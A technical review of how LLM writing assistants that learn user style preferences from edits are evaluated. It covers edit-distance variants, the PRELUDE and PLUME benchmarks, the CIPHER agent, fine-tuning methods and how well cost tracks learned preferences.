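| Replaces 100 tokens of a 1,000-token draft | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Replaces an 80-token draft with 20 new tokens | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replaces a 20-token draft with 80 new tokens | 80 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Values above 1 occur in practice. One of Misra and colleagues' agents averaged a cost of 1.079 on summaries, so the revision must have been longer than the draft in at least some rounds. Dividing by the draft's length also gives an agent a reason to write longer drafts.

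Normalizing edit distance by text length can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose each agent writes a 20-token email and a 400-token summary, and the user only substitutes tokens. The user changes 10 tokens in the first agent's email and 40 in its summary, for a raw total of 50. For the second agent, the user changes 2 tokens in the email and 80 in the summary, for a total of 82. The first agent has the lower raw total, but its average normalized distance is 0.30, compared with 0.15 for the second, because the normalized average gives the short email as much weight as the long summary. A developer who cares about the amount of rewriting would prefer the raw total, and one who cares about how much of a typical draft the user keeps would prefer the normalized average.

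Normalizing doesn't solve the haiku problem. The distance between the two haikus becomes 0.85, and their distances to the plain sentence become 0.76 and 0.81, so both haikus are now closer to the sentence than to each other.

Normalizing by length can still make the distance more informative on average. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* tested this with agents that each knew a different subset of a true profile. A language model rated how similar each agent's preferences were to the full profile, and the paper correlated these ratings with the distances. If the distance is useful, the correlation should be strongly negative, since an agent with better preferences should need fewer edits. Normalizing changed the correlation only from -0.39 to -0.42 on PRELUDE, but from -0.11 to -0.35 on PLUME, perhaps because PLUME compares independently written texts, which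 vary more in length than a draft and its revision.

### Many small edits or a few large ones

The formula that splits a draft's expected cost into the chance of rejection and the average distance after a rejection also works for a whole run. Let $p$ be the share of rounds in which the draft fails the satisfaction check, and let $m$ be the mean edit distance in those rounds. Then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = p \times m$$

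Suppose the user rejects 40 of one agent's 200 summaries and changes each of them by 150 tokens on average. The user rejects all 200 summaries from another agent but changes only 30 tokens in each. Both agents have an average cost of 30 and a total of 6,000:

$$0.2 \times 150 = 1.0 \times 30 = 30$$

In PRELUDE's summarization task, the first agent might have learned four of the five profiles perfectly but know nothing about the fifth, which applies in 40 rounds. The second might have a rough idea of all five but always write slightly too much. A developer would need to fix different things in each case.

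Calculating the split requires $m$ for the drafts the user rejected. Asking the user to rewrite every draft and averaging the edit distances would give a different number, because rejected drafts are likely to be worse than accepted ones and may differ in length.

Gao and colleagues plot the share of rounds with zero edit cost for CIPHER, the learning agent they propose. This share rose only slightly over the 200 rounds. They conclude that edits became smaller in general, and that CIPHER's improvement didn't come only from more drafts needing no edits.

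In a small test with three human editors, people left 60% of CIPHER's texts unedited, compared with 76.7% of the oracle agent's. Total edit distance per editor averaged 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle. If each agent supplied ten of the twenty texts, people changed an average of about 53 tokens in each CIPHER text they edited and 42 in each oracle text they edited. CIPHER's higher edit cost therefore came more from how often people edited than from how much they changed each time. With so few texts, a single long edit could alter this result.

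### Distances that count moves and copies

Translation researchers have long used translation edit rate, a distance that treats a moved passage as one edit. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) describe the operation it adds, called a shift, which moves any number of consecutive words any distance at a cost of 1. They admit that this cost is "somewhat arbitrary" and that other costs might agree better with human judgments.

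In their example, a machine translation begins "this week the Saudis denied", and the reference begins "Saudi Arabia denied this week". Later in the sentence, the reference includes "American", which the translation lacks. One shift moves "this week", two substitutions turn "the Saudis" into "Saudi Arabia", and one insertion adds "American". That makes four edits, where Levenshtein distance would count six. Dividing by the 13 words of the reference gives a rate of 31%. Shifts solve only part of the problem, because the rate still counts the two substitutions, which hardly affect the meaning.

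Shifts also make the shortest sequence of edits much harder to find. In *Edit Distance with Move Operations*, Shapira and Storer prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known fast method always finds the exact answer. Programs therefore use approximations. Snover and colleagues try possible shifts, make the one that reduces the Levenshtein distance most, and repeat until no shift helps. They then add the number of shifts to the remaining distance.

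Shapira and Storer's program finds the longest passage that occurs in both texts, replaces it with a single new symbol, and then does the same with the next longest. In the earlier example of a 100-token draft, if A stands for the first 40 tokens and B for the other 60, the draft becomes AB and the revision becomes BA. Turning AB into BA takes one deletion and one insertion of A. The program counts these as one move because they involve the same symbol, so the cost falls from 80 to 1.

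Other researchers allow more operations on whole passages. *Edit distance with multiple block operations* (Gonen, Shapira and colleagues) includes copying and deleting passages, and gives a method whose result is at most five times the true minimum. *Edit Distance with Block Operations* (Gańczorz, Gawrychowski and colleagues) studies approximations for several combinations of such operations.

Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, designed a distance to measure editing effort. It measures how much new information the revision adds to the draft, without searching for edits. It uses LZ77, a compression method that reads a text from left to right and divides it into phrases. Each phrase is the longest passage that has occurred earlier in the text, or a single new symbol if nothing matches, so a more repetitive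 text needs fewer phrases.

If $S$ is the draft, $T$ is the revision, and $\mathrm{LZ}$ is the number of phrases, the distance is

$$d(S \to T) = \mathrm{LZ}(S \mid T) - \mathrm{LZ}(S)$$

Here $S \mid T$ means the draft followed by a separator and then the revision. Subtracting the number of phrases in the draft gives roughly the number needed to build the revision from pieces of the draft and new material. In the 100-token example, the program copies the last 60 tokens as one phrase and the first 40 as another, so the revision takes two phrases.

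The table below compares the three methods for a 100-word draft in which every word is different. For simplicity, it treats words as the symbols and leaves the separator out of the phrase count.

| Revision | Levenshtein distance | Edits with shifts | LZ77 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One word in the middle replaced by a new one | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| First 40 words moved to the end | 80 | 1 | 2 |
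| 40 words cut from the middle | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| 40 new words added at the end | 40 | 40 | 41 |

Deleting text adds almost nothing to the compression distance, while writing new text still adds a lot. Using it instead of Levenshtein distance in PRELUDE would therefore greatly reduce the penalty for overlong drafts. Correcting a wrong year would still count as much as correcting any other word.

The method can also account for text that the user copied from elsewhere. Devatine and Abraham had accounting experts correct a language model's answers using reference texts, from which the experts could paste whole passages. In one version of the calculation, the researchers attached the reference text to the draft before comparing it with the revision, so a pasted passage could count as a single phrase. A benchmark could do the same with the article that the agent had to summarize. A user who restored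 a missing sentence by copying it from the article would then add only a phrase or two to the cost, whereas Levenshtein distance would count every token.

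## How agents lower the cost and what they score

An agent can use past edits to improve its prompt, or a developer can train the agent's language model on them. Gao and colleagues chose to improve the prompt, because training a separate copy of GPT-4 for each of millions of users would be expensive and could undo safety guarantees that rest on tests of the original model. Their agent, CIPHER, stores a short description of the user's apparent preferences with each past document and looks up the most relevant descriptions when a new document arrives.

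### CIPHER step by step

In round $t$, CIPHER does the following:

1. A small language model, either MPNET or BERT, turns the new document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. CIPHER finds the $k$ past documents with the most similar vectors and takes the preference stored with each.
2. If $k$ is greater than 1, GPT-4 merges these preferences into one short phrase, $f_t$, and keeps what comes up most often. With $k = 1$, the stored preference becomes $f_t$ unchanged. In the first round there is nothing to retrieve, so $f_t$ is empty.
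3. GPT-4 writes the draft from the document and $f_t$.
4. The user returns a revision, and the agent incurs the edit cost.
5. CIPHER stores a preference $\tilde f_t$ with the document, for use in later rounds.

The last step depends on the size of the edit:

$$\tilde f_t = \begin{cases} f_t & \text{if } \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t) \leq \delta \\ \text{GPT-4's explanation of the edit} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

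Here $\delta$ is a small tolerance. If the user hardly changed the draft, CIPHER treats the preference it guessed as correct and stores it again. It doesn't ask GPT-4 to explain the edit, because GPT-4 would wrongly infer from an empty edit that the user has no preferences.

A milder form of this problem remains when the guess is half right. Suppose CIPHER correctly writes the Puerto Plata summary in bullet points but makes it too long, and the user shortens it. GPT-4 then has to infer the user's preference from the long list and the short one, and the obvious answer is "brief". The prompt for this step doesn't include the old guess, so the new guess will include "bullet points" only if GPT-4 takes into account the revision's format as well as what the user changed.

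CIPHER adds at most three calls to GPT-4 per round. It stores phrases rather than whole texts, which also keeps its prompts short.

### The comparison agents

Besides the no-learning agent and the oracle agent, Gao and colleagues ran four other kinds of agent, all with GPT-4:

- The *explore-then-exploit* agent writes five drafts without learning anything. It then infers a single preference from those five edits and uses it in the other 195 rounds.
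- The *continual* agent also works with a single preference, but infers it again in every round from all past edits.
- The *edit-examples* agent (ICL-edit in the paper) retrieves five past drafts from similar documents, with their revisions, and puts them into the prompt in full. It never describes the preference in words.
- The *explain-first* agent (CoT-edit) retrieves the same kind of examples, but has to write down the preference they show before it writes the draft.

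The first two can't adapt to the type of document, which is a serious handicap in a benchmark with four or five profiles per task.

### Results in PRELUDE

The table gives average totals over three runs of 200 rounds, with the cost per round in parentheses. "Gap closed" is the share of the distance between the no-learning agent and the oracle that an agent covered:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{C_{\text{no learning}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{no learning}} - C_{\text{oracle}}}$$

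| Agent | Summaries | Gap closed | Emails | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 6,573 (33) | 100% | 1,851 (9) | 100% |
| No learning | 48,269 (241) | 0% | 31,103 (156) | 0% |
| Explore-then-exploit | 65,218 (326) | −41% | 24,562 (123) | 22% |
| Continual | 57,915 (290) | −23% | 26,852 (134) | 15% |
| Edit-examples, MPNET | 38,560 (193) | 23% | 32,405 (162) | −4% |
| Edit-examples, BERT | 39,734 (199) | 20% | 30,949 (155) | 1% |
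| Explain-first, MPNET | 40,747 (204) | 18% | 24,292 (121) | 23% |
| Explain-first, BERT | 41,088 (205) | 17% | 24,301 (122) | 23% |
| CIPHER, $k=1$, MPNET | 33,926 (170) | 34% | 10,781 (54) | 69% |
| CIPHER, $k=5$, MPNET | 32,974 (165) | 37% | 10,058 (50) | 72% |
| CIPHER, $k=1$, BERT | 37,637 (188) | 25% | 12,634 (63) | 63% |
| CIPHER, $k=5$, BERT | 35,811 (179) | 30% | 8,391 (42) | 78% |

Every version of CIPHER had a lower edit-distance cost than every other learning agent on both tasks. In summarization, though, the user still made about five times as many edits with even the best version as with the oracle.

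The best version of CIPHER differs between the tasks, and choosing it after seeing the results slightly overstates CIPHER's performance. Using MPNET with $k = 5$, fixed in advance for both tasks, would have closed 37% of the gap in summaries and 72% in emails. The email totals also vary a lot between runs. CIPHER with BERT and $k = 5$ has a standard deviation of 3,038 around its mean of 8,391, so three runs can't establish that it is better than the MPNET version, which scored 10,058.

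CIPHER also uses relatively few tokens. With MPNET and $k = 5$, it used about 300,000 GPT-4 input and output tokens over the 200 summaries, twice as many as the no-learning agent. The edit-examples agent with MPNET used 800,000. On emails it used 1.2 million, more than seven times as many as the no-learning agent, without reducing the user's editing.

If an agent is learning, its cost per round should fall over time. Gao and colleagues found a notable fall in normalized cost for all versions of CIPHER in summarization. In email writing, they report a notable fall only for the MPNET version with $k = 5$, not for the BERT version that had the lowest total cost.

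### Why one preference can be worse than none

In summarization, the two agents with a single preference did worse than the agent that ignored all edits. Gao and colleagues suggest that a preference pushes the model into a particular style, which leads to more edits when the style is wrong. The style was usually wrong here, since the preferences these two agents inferred were closer to the true profile than to any other in only 22% and 23% of rounds. An agent that always guessed the same profile would be right in 20% of rounds.

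But plain prose is also wrong for nearly every profile, and the simulated user, GPT-4, rewrites it thoroughly. The token counts offer a further explanation for the extra cost. The GPT-4 agent without learning wrote about 220 tokens per summarization round. The explore-then-exploit agent wrote about 415, nearly all of them in drafts, since it infers a preference only once. When the user replaces a draft almost completely, the edit distance is close to the length of the longer text, so replacing a 415-token story with a list has a far higher edit cost than replacing a 220-token paragraph with one.

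In emails, the explore-then-exploit agent and the no-learning agent both wrote about 400 tokens per round, and the single preference helped. The email profiles also have more in common, so a compromise between them does less damage.

The explore-then-exploit agent's results also depend on luck. All five kinds of document appear among the first five in only about 4% of random orders, so the agent usually commits without seeing every profile. Its summarization total has a standard deviation of 17,466, compared with 957 for the no-learning agent.

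### Where CIPHER goes wrong

Gao and colleagues reviewed CIPHER's summarization failures by hand and found that most came from the step in which GPT-4 explains an edit. GPT-4 often missed the user's preferences for "brief", "short sentences" and second-person narrative. From question-and-answer revisions, it sometimes inferred only that the user likes a consistent format.

Merging the retrieved preferences makes them vaguer. If some phrases include "second-person narrative" and others just "narrative", the merged phrase often drops the second person. Some preferences also persist in contexts where they don't apply. In round 193, CIPHER's description for scientific abstracts was "Concise, conversational, and whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis". The user's actual profile for abstracts includes emojis but nothing about bullet points.

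Retrieval caused fewer problems in summarization. With MPNET and $k = 5$, 76% of the retrieved documents were of the same kind as the new one. The errors were understandable, such as retrieving movie reviews for an encyclopedia article on a related topic. One wrong document in five rarely matters because GPT-4 keeps only the most common preferences.

In emails, retrieval accuracy was between 25% and 27%, about what random choice among the four kinds of notes would give. This is strange because three of the kinds are about research papers and the fourth is about personal problems, so a method that could only tell personal problems from research would be right half the time. Either the retrieval or its measurement went wrong.

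The edit-examples agent's results suggest that retrieval works poorly for emails, since that agent finds its examples with the same vectors and helped in summaries but not in emails. If so, CIPHER closed up to 78% of the gap in emails while retrieving more or less random past rounds. The tolerance rule may explain how. Whenever a preference leads to a light edit, CIPHER stores it again with the new document, so preferences that suit several kinds of email spread through the history. This would lower the edit cost without teaching the agent which preference goes with which notes.

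### Fine-tuning on edits

Misra and colleagues train the agent's language model on logs of edits before the 200 scored rounds begin. Each summarization log contains 20,000 edited summaries, which would take one person five and a half years to produce at ten a day. A developer would probably have to pool edits from many people, and the agent would learn what those edits have in common.

Each log entry consists of a document $x_i$, a draft $y_i$ and a revision $y'_i$. The first way to use the log is *supervised fine-tuning*, which treats the revision as the target output and ignores the draft. Training makes the revisions as probable as possible by maximizing $\ell_{\text{SUP}}(\pi)$, the average of $\log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$ over all entries.

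The second is to treat each edit as a comparison that the revision won. Misra and colleagues use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a standard method for training on comparisons, which maximizes

$$\ell_{\text{PREF}}(\pi) = \operatorname{mean}_i\; \log\sigma\bigl(b\,[\,s(x_i, y'_i) - s(x_i, y_i)\,]\bigr)$$

Here $s(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how much more probable a text $y$ is under the new agent than under the original one. Training raises this score for the revision relative to the draft. The number $b$ controls how far the new agent departs from the original for a given set of comparisons.

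The third signal is the edit distance itself. A model learns from the log to predict a draft's edit distance, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to write drafts with a low predicted edit distance. The agent may find drafts whose prediction is low only because the log contains nothing like them. Misra and colleagues therefore use a pessimistic version, which takes the highest prediction for each draft among all the models that fit the log about equally well. They consider this impractical to compute in general, and analyzed the method without running it.

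### What the theorems predict

For each signal, Misra and colleagues bound how much worse the trained agent performs than the optimal policy $\pi_\star$. They measure performance by expected edit cost plus the penalty for deviating from the original agent.

For supervised fine-tuning, part of the shortfall may remain however large the log is:

$$\text{shortfall} \leq \epsilon + O\bigl((1 - \gamma_{\min})\, D(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\star)\bigr)$$

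More data shrinks $\epsilon$. The second term depends on the original agent's average distance from the optimum, $D$, and on $\gamma_{\min}$, the user's minimum chance of producing the best text in one edit. In the earlier example with a paragraph and a list, the original agent writes a list 50% of the time and the optimal agent writes one 75% of the time. After the user's edits, 70% of the texts are lists, so an agent that imitates the revisions perfectly writes a list 70% of the time.

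Retraining on fresh edits would get closer, raising the share of lists to 74% and then 74.8% over the next two rounds of training. Misra and colleagues prove that repeating this in longer and longer stages makes the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grow only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, but they didn't test it.

DPO has no such floor. In the example, three out of four edits that change the format produce a list, and perfect training with $b = 1$ recovers the optimal 75%. (Smaller values overshoot. With $b = 0.5$ the agent would write 90% lists, and the experiments used 0.5 and 0.1.) Instead, DPO may need a great many edits. For a shortfall of at most $\epsilon$, it is enough to have

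$$n \gtrsim \frac{C_{\text{PREF}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta^2\,\sigma'(-V_{\max})^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from, $\delta$ is now the accepted chance of failure, and $V_{\max}$ limits how far a policy can move from the original agent. The coefficient $C_{\text{PREF}}$ measures coverage. It is large if the log says little about the texts that a new policy would write.

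Learning from cost has a coverage requirement of its own:

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta) + \bar C_\star^2\, d\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad \bar C_\star^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of possible cost models and $d$ measures how complicated they are. If the original agent writes the list 1% of the time and the optimal agent always does, $\bar C_\star^2$ is 100, compared with 1.25 in the example above. The method therefore works best when the original agent sometimes produces good drafts and cost is a simple function of the draft.

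Learning from cost is also the only one of the three methods whose guarantee doesn't depend on the balance equation. An editor who leaves every good draft alone violates that equation but still produces costs that a model can learn to predict. This method's theorem therefore fits PRELUDE's user best, but Misra and colleagues left the method out of their experiments.

### Two ways to combine the signals

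Since each method can fail where another succeeds, Misra and colleagues also combine them. Their *early ensemble* trains one agent on both objectives at once, maximizing $\ell_{\text{PREF}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{SUP}}$. DPO depends only on the difference between revision and draft, so it can lower the probability of a good revision as long as it lowers the draft's probability more. Adding $\ell_{\text{SUP}}$ keeps the revision probable.

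Their *late ensemble* trains three agents separately (supervised, DPO and early ensemble) and chooses one of them in each scored round. A bandit algorithm makes the choice, balancing the use of the agent that has done best so far against the need to try the others. It picks the policy $\pi$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

where $C(\pi)$ is the total edit cost of that policy so far and $N(\pi)$ is the number of times it has written the draft. The second term is a bonus for policies with few trials.

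Suppose that after 100 rounds policy A has written 70 drafts at an average cost of 50, B has written 20 at an average of 80, and C has written 10 at an average of 120. With $\alpha = 150$, the values are about 12, 8 and 18. The algorithm picks B, which has the lowest value. A has a lower average cost, but B's average is less certain because it comes from only 20 drafts.

Misra and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 150, roughly the original agent's average edit cost. This suggests that their bandit counts raw edits, although their results use edit distances divided by draft length. Those normalized costs are mostly below 1, so a bonus of that size would outweigh them and the bandit would choose each agent in turn, whatever its cost. If the bandit does count raw edits, it may favor an agent that isn't the best by the published score.

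### Strong and weak users

The agent is Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4. Misra and colleagues trained it separately on the strong user's logs and on those of the weak user, who edits for only part of the profile at a time. The table gives the mean normalized cost over three runs, with the strong user editing the test drafts.

| Agent | Summaries, strong log | Summaries, weak log | Emails, strong log | Emails, weak log |
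|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results of supervised fine-tuning match the theory's predictions. In summarization, training on the strong user's log cut the edit-distance cost to 0.54, but training on the weak user's log cut it only to 0.93, which is hardly better than no training. The weak user makes only some of the needed revisions, so an agent that imitates those revisions writes texts that still need the others.

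DPO beat supervised fine-tuning on both tasks when the log came from the weak user. Its result for summaries with the strong user's log is harder to explain. Its edit cost of 1.08 was higher than both the original agent's and its own with the weak user's log. DPO and the early ensemble were the two agents that tended to repeat themselves up to the token limit. Misra and colleagues also chose the training settings by the probability the agent assigned to 200 held-out revisions, which doesn't necessarily lead to the lowest edit cost.

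The early ensemble had by far the lowest edit-distance cost in summarization, less than half that of either method alone. It did poorly on emails with the weak log, and Misra and colleagues suspect that a bad choice of $\lambda$ was the reason. In summarization, it sometimes used the wrong profile. It wrote questions and answers for a scientific text that called for an inquisitive post with emojis, and a paragraph for a text that called for questions and answers.

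Misra and colleagues recommend the late ensemble because it has the smallest worst-case gap to the best agent across the four settings. The evidence is thin, because the gap is 0.159 for the late ensemble and 0.161 for the early one, a far smaller difference than the variation between runs. In emails with the strong log, the late ensemble's cost of 0.420 was slightly higher than that of each of the three agents it chooses from. That can only be chance, because switching between agents based on past rounds can't be worse on average than always using the worst one.

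These numbers can't be compared with CIPHER's because the models, documents and unit of cost all differ, and CIPHER's total includes the rounds in which it was still learning. Misra and colleagues' tables also have no oracle agent, so they don't show how much of the 0.21 a perfect guess would have removed.

### A different model as the user

Misra and colleagues trained these agents on Qwen's edits. The next table gives the costs when Llama 3.3 70B edited the agents' test drafts.

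| Agent | Summaries, strong log | Summaries, weak log | Emails, strong log | Emails, weak log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Supervised | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| DPO | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Early ensemble | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Late ensemble | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

All twenty costs are lower with Llama as the simulated user than with Qwen, the model whose edits the agents had learned from. The cost also fell for the original agent, which hadn't learned from any user, so the drop doesn't mean that the agents worked better for Llama. Llama must edit less, perhaps because the drafts also come from a Llama model and already resemble what it would write.

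Comparing each agent with the original one removes most of this effect. In summaries with the strong log, the early ensemble had 22% of the original agent's cost under both users, and the supervised agent had 57% under Qwen and 58% under Llama, so what the agents learned there carried over almost completely. This is a narrow test, though, because both users are language models that follow the same written profiles.

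### Later methods

Research on writing assistants has since moved toward other scores. *PREDICT* and its successor PROSE come with the PLUME benchmark, where the user doesn't edit. PROSE repeatedly refines its guess at the user's preferences and checks it against several of the user's texts. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) uses PLUME's tasks and preferences but doesn't learn from user examples. It represents preferred traits as steering vectors, which change a model's internal activity while it writes, and tests them in one shot.

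*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) uses a simulated user who has hidden style preferences and comments on one or two of them after each response. It reports how often a language-model judge prefers one agent's answers to another's.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* keeps the edits and compares three agents: one without personalization, one that sees past edited summaries, and one that updates a running list of preferences. The agents are deliberately simple and resemble those of the earlier studies, because the paper is mainly about the editors.

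Studies with real users have also measured edits, though without hidden profiles. *StepWrite* (2025) tests a speech-to-text tool and counts the words that participants inserted, deleted or replaced before they accepted a draft. Plain dictation needed significantly more edits than StepWrite or ChatGPT, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

*PersonaMail* (2026) measures time instead. Its email assistant asks users about their intentions and remembers their preferences. The first email took about as long as with a Gemini baseline, but later ones averaged 8 minutes 55 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 24 seconds for the baseline. This measure includes the time users spent describing what they wanted, which an edit distance would leave out.

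## Does a lower cost mean the preference was learned?

In PRELUDE, researchers can check whether an agent with a low edit cost also has a correct idea of the user's preferences, because they know the true profile and several agents write their guesses down. Gao and colleagues count a guess as correct if it is closer to the true profile than to any other profile in the task. *Preference accuracy* is the share of rounds with a correct guess:

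$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\Bigl[d_t = \arg\max_{d}\; \mathrm{BERTScore}\bigl(f_t, F(d)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

As before, $d_t$ is the document's source, $f_t$ is the agent's guess and $F(d)$ is the profile for source $d$. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing a language model's vectors for their words. Random guessing would be right for 20% of summaries and 25% of emails.

Agents with better guesses generally had lower costs. All four versions of CIPHER had higher preference accuracy than the other learning agents that write down a preference, and all four had lower costs. Among the four versions, though, the relationship almost reverses:

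| Version of CIPHER | Accuracy, summaries | Cost, summaries | Accuracy, emails | Cost, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$, BERT | 56.5% | 37,637 | 48.7% | 12,634 |
| $k=1$, MPNET | 52.0% | 33,926 | 43.5% | 10,781 |
| $k=5$, MPNET | 47.8% | 32,974 | 46.7% | 10,058 |
| $k=5$, BERT | 47.8% | 35,811 | 36.3% | 8,391 |

In both tasks, the version that guessed the user's preferences most accurately had the highest cost. For emails, the version that guessed them least accurately had the lowest cost, so a developer choosing by cost would have picked it. Costs vary too much between runs for this to show that inaccurate guesses help.

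That version also cut the edit cost of emails by 73% compared with the agent that learns nothing, although its retrieval of past emails was close to chance. If the retrieval figures are right, an agent that greatly lowers the cost may have learned only a description broad enough to suit several kinds of email.

### Agents that know part of the profile

Comparing finished agents is a crude test because they differ in many ways besides the quality of their guesses. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. Their agents don't learn. Each receives a fixed subset of the true profile, and there is one agent for every possible subset. The profile "bullet points, parallel structure, brief" therefore has eight agents, ranging from one with no preferences to one with all three. Each agent does its task five times,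 and the researchers compute the correlation between the quality of the agents' preferences and the edit distance.

In PRELUDE, the correlation between preference accuracy and edit distance was -0.43, so accuracy accounts for about 18% of the variation in edit distance (0.43² ≈ 0.18). The correlation weakened to -0.09 when the user wrote a new text from the source document instead of editing the draft. In PLUME, where the user also writes independently but the profiles are different, the correlation was 0.01.

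The same four researchers had already run this test in *PREDICT*, where the three correlations were -0.35, -0.03 and -0.07. In both versions, the link was moderate with editing and almost absent without it. The correlations for single tasks changed more between versions. For emails in PRELUDE, the correlation was 0.05 in the first version, which is slightly in the wrong direction, and -0.26 in the second.

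The way preference accuracy is scored may partly explain its weak link with edit distance. Each guess is marked right or wrong, so an agent that knows two of the three entries for encyclopedia articles can get the same mark as one that knows all three. But edit distance was no more closely linked to the language model's ratings of how similar the guessed preferences were to the true profile, even though those ratings allow partial credit.

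The mix of agents also affects the result. The news profile, which describes a story for young children, has six entries and therefore 64 possible subsets. The movie-review profile, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues list with a single entry, has two. If every subset counted equally, the news profile would supply 64 of the 138 summarization agents, and so nearly half of the evidence on summaries.

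A more important limitation is that these agents' preferences are incomplete but never wrong. A learning agent can also infer wrong preferences, as CIPHER did when it inferred bullet points for a user who wanted tweets. Wrong preferences can lead to a high edit cost in PRELUDE, as the results of the two single-preference agents on summaries showed. A test that included such mistakes might find a stronger correlation.

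### Why the link is weak

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues trace the problem partly to the satisfaction check, which can give partly and fully compliant drafts the same cost of zero. When a draft is accepted, CIPHER also keeps the guess behind it, even if that guess is incomplete. For example, if GPT-4 accepts a short bulleted summary that lacks parallel structure, CIPHER stores "brief bullet points" as the correct preference. As long as drafts based on that description pass the check, CIPHER has no evidence that the description is incomplete.

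They also object that the profiles overlap and partly match a language model's default style. An agent that has learned only "brief" satisfies part of the profile for most summaries without knowing what kind of document it is summarizing. It can satisfy some other preferences without learning anything, because the model already writes that way.

The problem is bigger in emails, where learning has far less room to make a difference than in summaries. When the researchers reran PRELUDE, they scored the drafts with their preference-match score, which runs from -2 to +2. Emails from an agent with no preferences averaged 0.86, close to the 1 that means a text "somewhat exhibits" a preference, while the oracle agent's emails averaged 1.57. For summaries, the two agents' averages were -0.74 and 1.62.

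Their last objection is that the agent's draft influences how the user revises it. In the hot-dog example, the user wanted a text for young children but kept the agent's mistaken question-and-answer format. The edit cost was probably lower than if the user had also replaced the format, so it only partly reflected the agent's wrong guess.

It is less clear that the simulated user did anything wrong. Nothing in "style targeted to young children" rules out questions, and a person who doesn't mind a format has no reason to remove it. The edit distance may be a fair measure of the user's work here, even though it is misleading about what the agent knows. The example is also a single constructed case. It pairs an encyclopedia article with one entry from the news profile, a combination that doesn't occur in PRELUDE, and the researchers didn't measure how often drafts influence revisions this way.

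### PLUME and the preference-match score

In PLUME, GPT-4o plays the user. The agent compares the user's text with its own and updates its guess about the user's preferences. It sees five examples per user. The agent knows which user it is writing for, and each user has only one profile, so it doesn't have to work out which preferences apply to a document. The researchers consider that a separate problem from inferring the preferences.

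Each new profile has four entries, and the profiles within each task follow a common pattern. The researchers chose entries that overlap as little as possible and that a language model wouldn't satisfy by default.

| Document | Profile in PRELUDE | Profile in PLUME |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | bullet points, parallel structure, brief | rhyming structure, modern slang, semicolons when possible, style of a screenplay |
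| Personal problem (email) | informal, conversational, short, no closing | intensely emotional, alliterations, formal tone, second-person narrative |
| Review of a paper (email) | casual tone, positive, clear, call to action | sharply critical, short and punchy sentences, parenthetical asides, assertive expressions |

PLUME's preferences are much easier to detect, but they are also stranger. Gao and colleagues imagined a purpose for each of their profiles, such as taking notes, but it is hard to think of one for an encyclopedia summary written as a rhyming screenplay. Some entries still fit together badly, such as the profile for forum posts, which calls for headers and sub-headers in the style of a tweet. Doing well in PLUME shows that an agent can recognize conspicuous features of style, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would notice a preference for slightly shorter paragraphs.

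The preference-match score replaces edit distance as the main measure of the agent's writing. For a text $y$ and a profile with $m$ entries $f^*_1, \dots, f^*_m$, it is

$$M(y, f^*) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} J(y, f^*_i)$$

where $J$ is GPT-4o's rating of how clearly the text shows one entry, from -2 ("clearly contradicts") to +2 ("clearly exhibits"). A text that clearly shows three of four entries and is neutral on the fourth scores 1.5, while one that shows all four scores 2. PRELUDE's check might accept both. Ties are still possible, since a text that clearly shows three entries and clearly contradicts the fourth scores 1, and so does a text that "somewhat" shows all four.

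The score covers only what the profile lists. If an agent adds hashtags that the user never wanted, it is penalized only if the hashtags conflict with an entry in the profile. A user who edits would delete the hashtags, which would increase the edit distance. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant preferences are difficult to detect with their measures.

### Is the new score better?

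In PLUME, repeating the subset test with the new score gave a correlation of 0.73 with judged similarity, the strongest for this pair of measures in any version of the benchmark. The table compares this with the other combinations. A good measure would have correlations near -1 for edit distance and near +1 for preference match.

| Correlation between | PRELUDE | PRELUDE without editing | PLUME |
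|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance and preference accuracy | -0.43 | -0.09 | 0.01 |
| Edit distance and judged similarity | -0.39 | -0.20 | -0.11 |
| Preference match and preference accuracy | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Preference match and judged similarity | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

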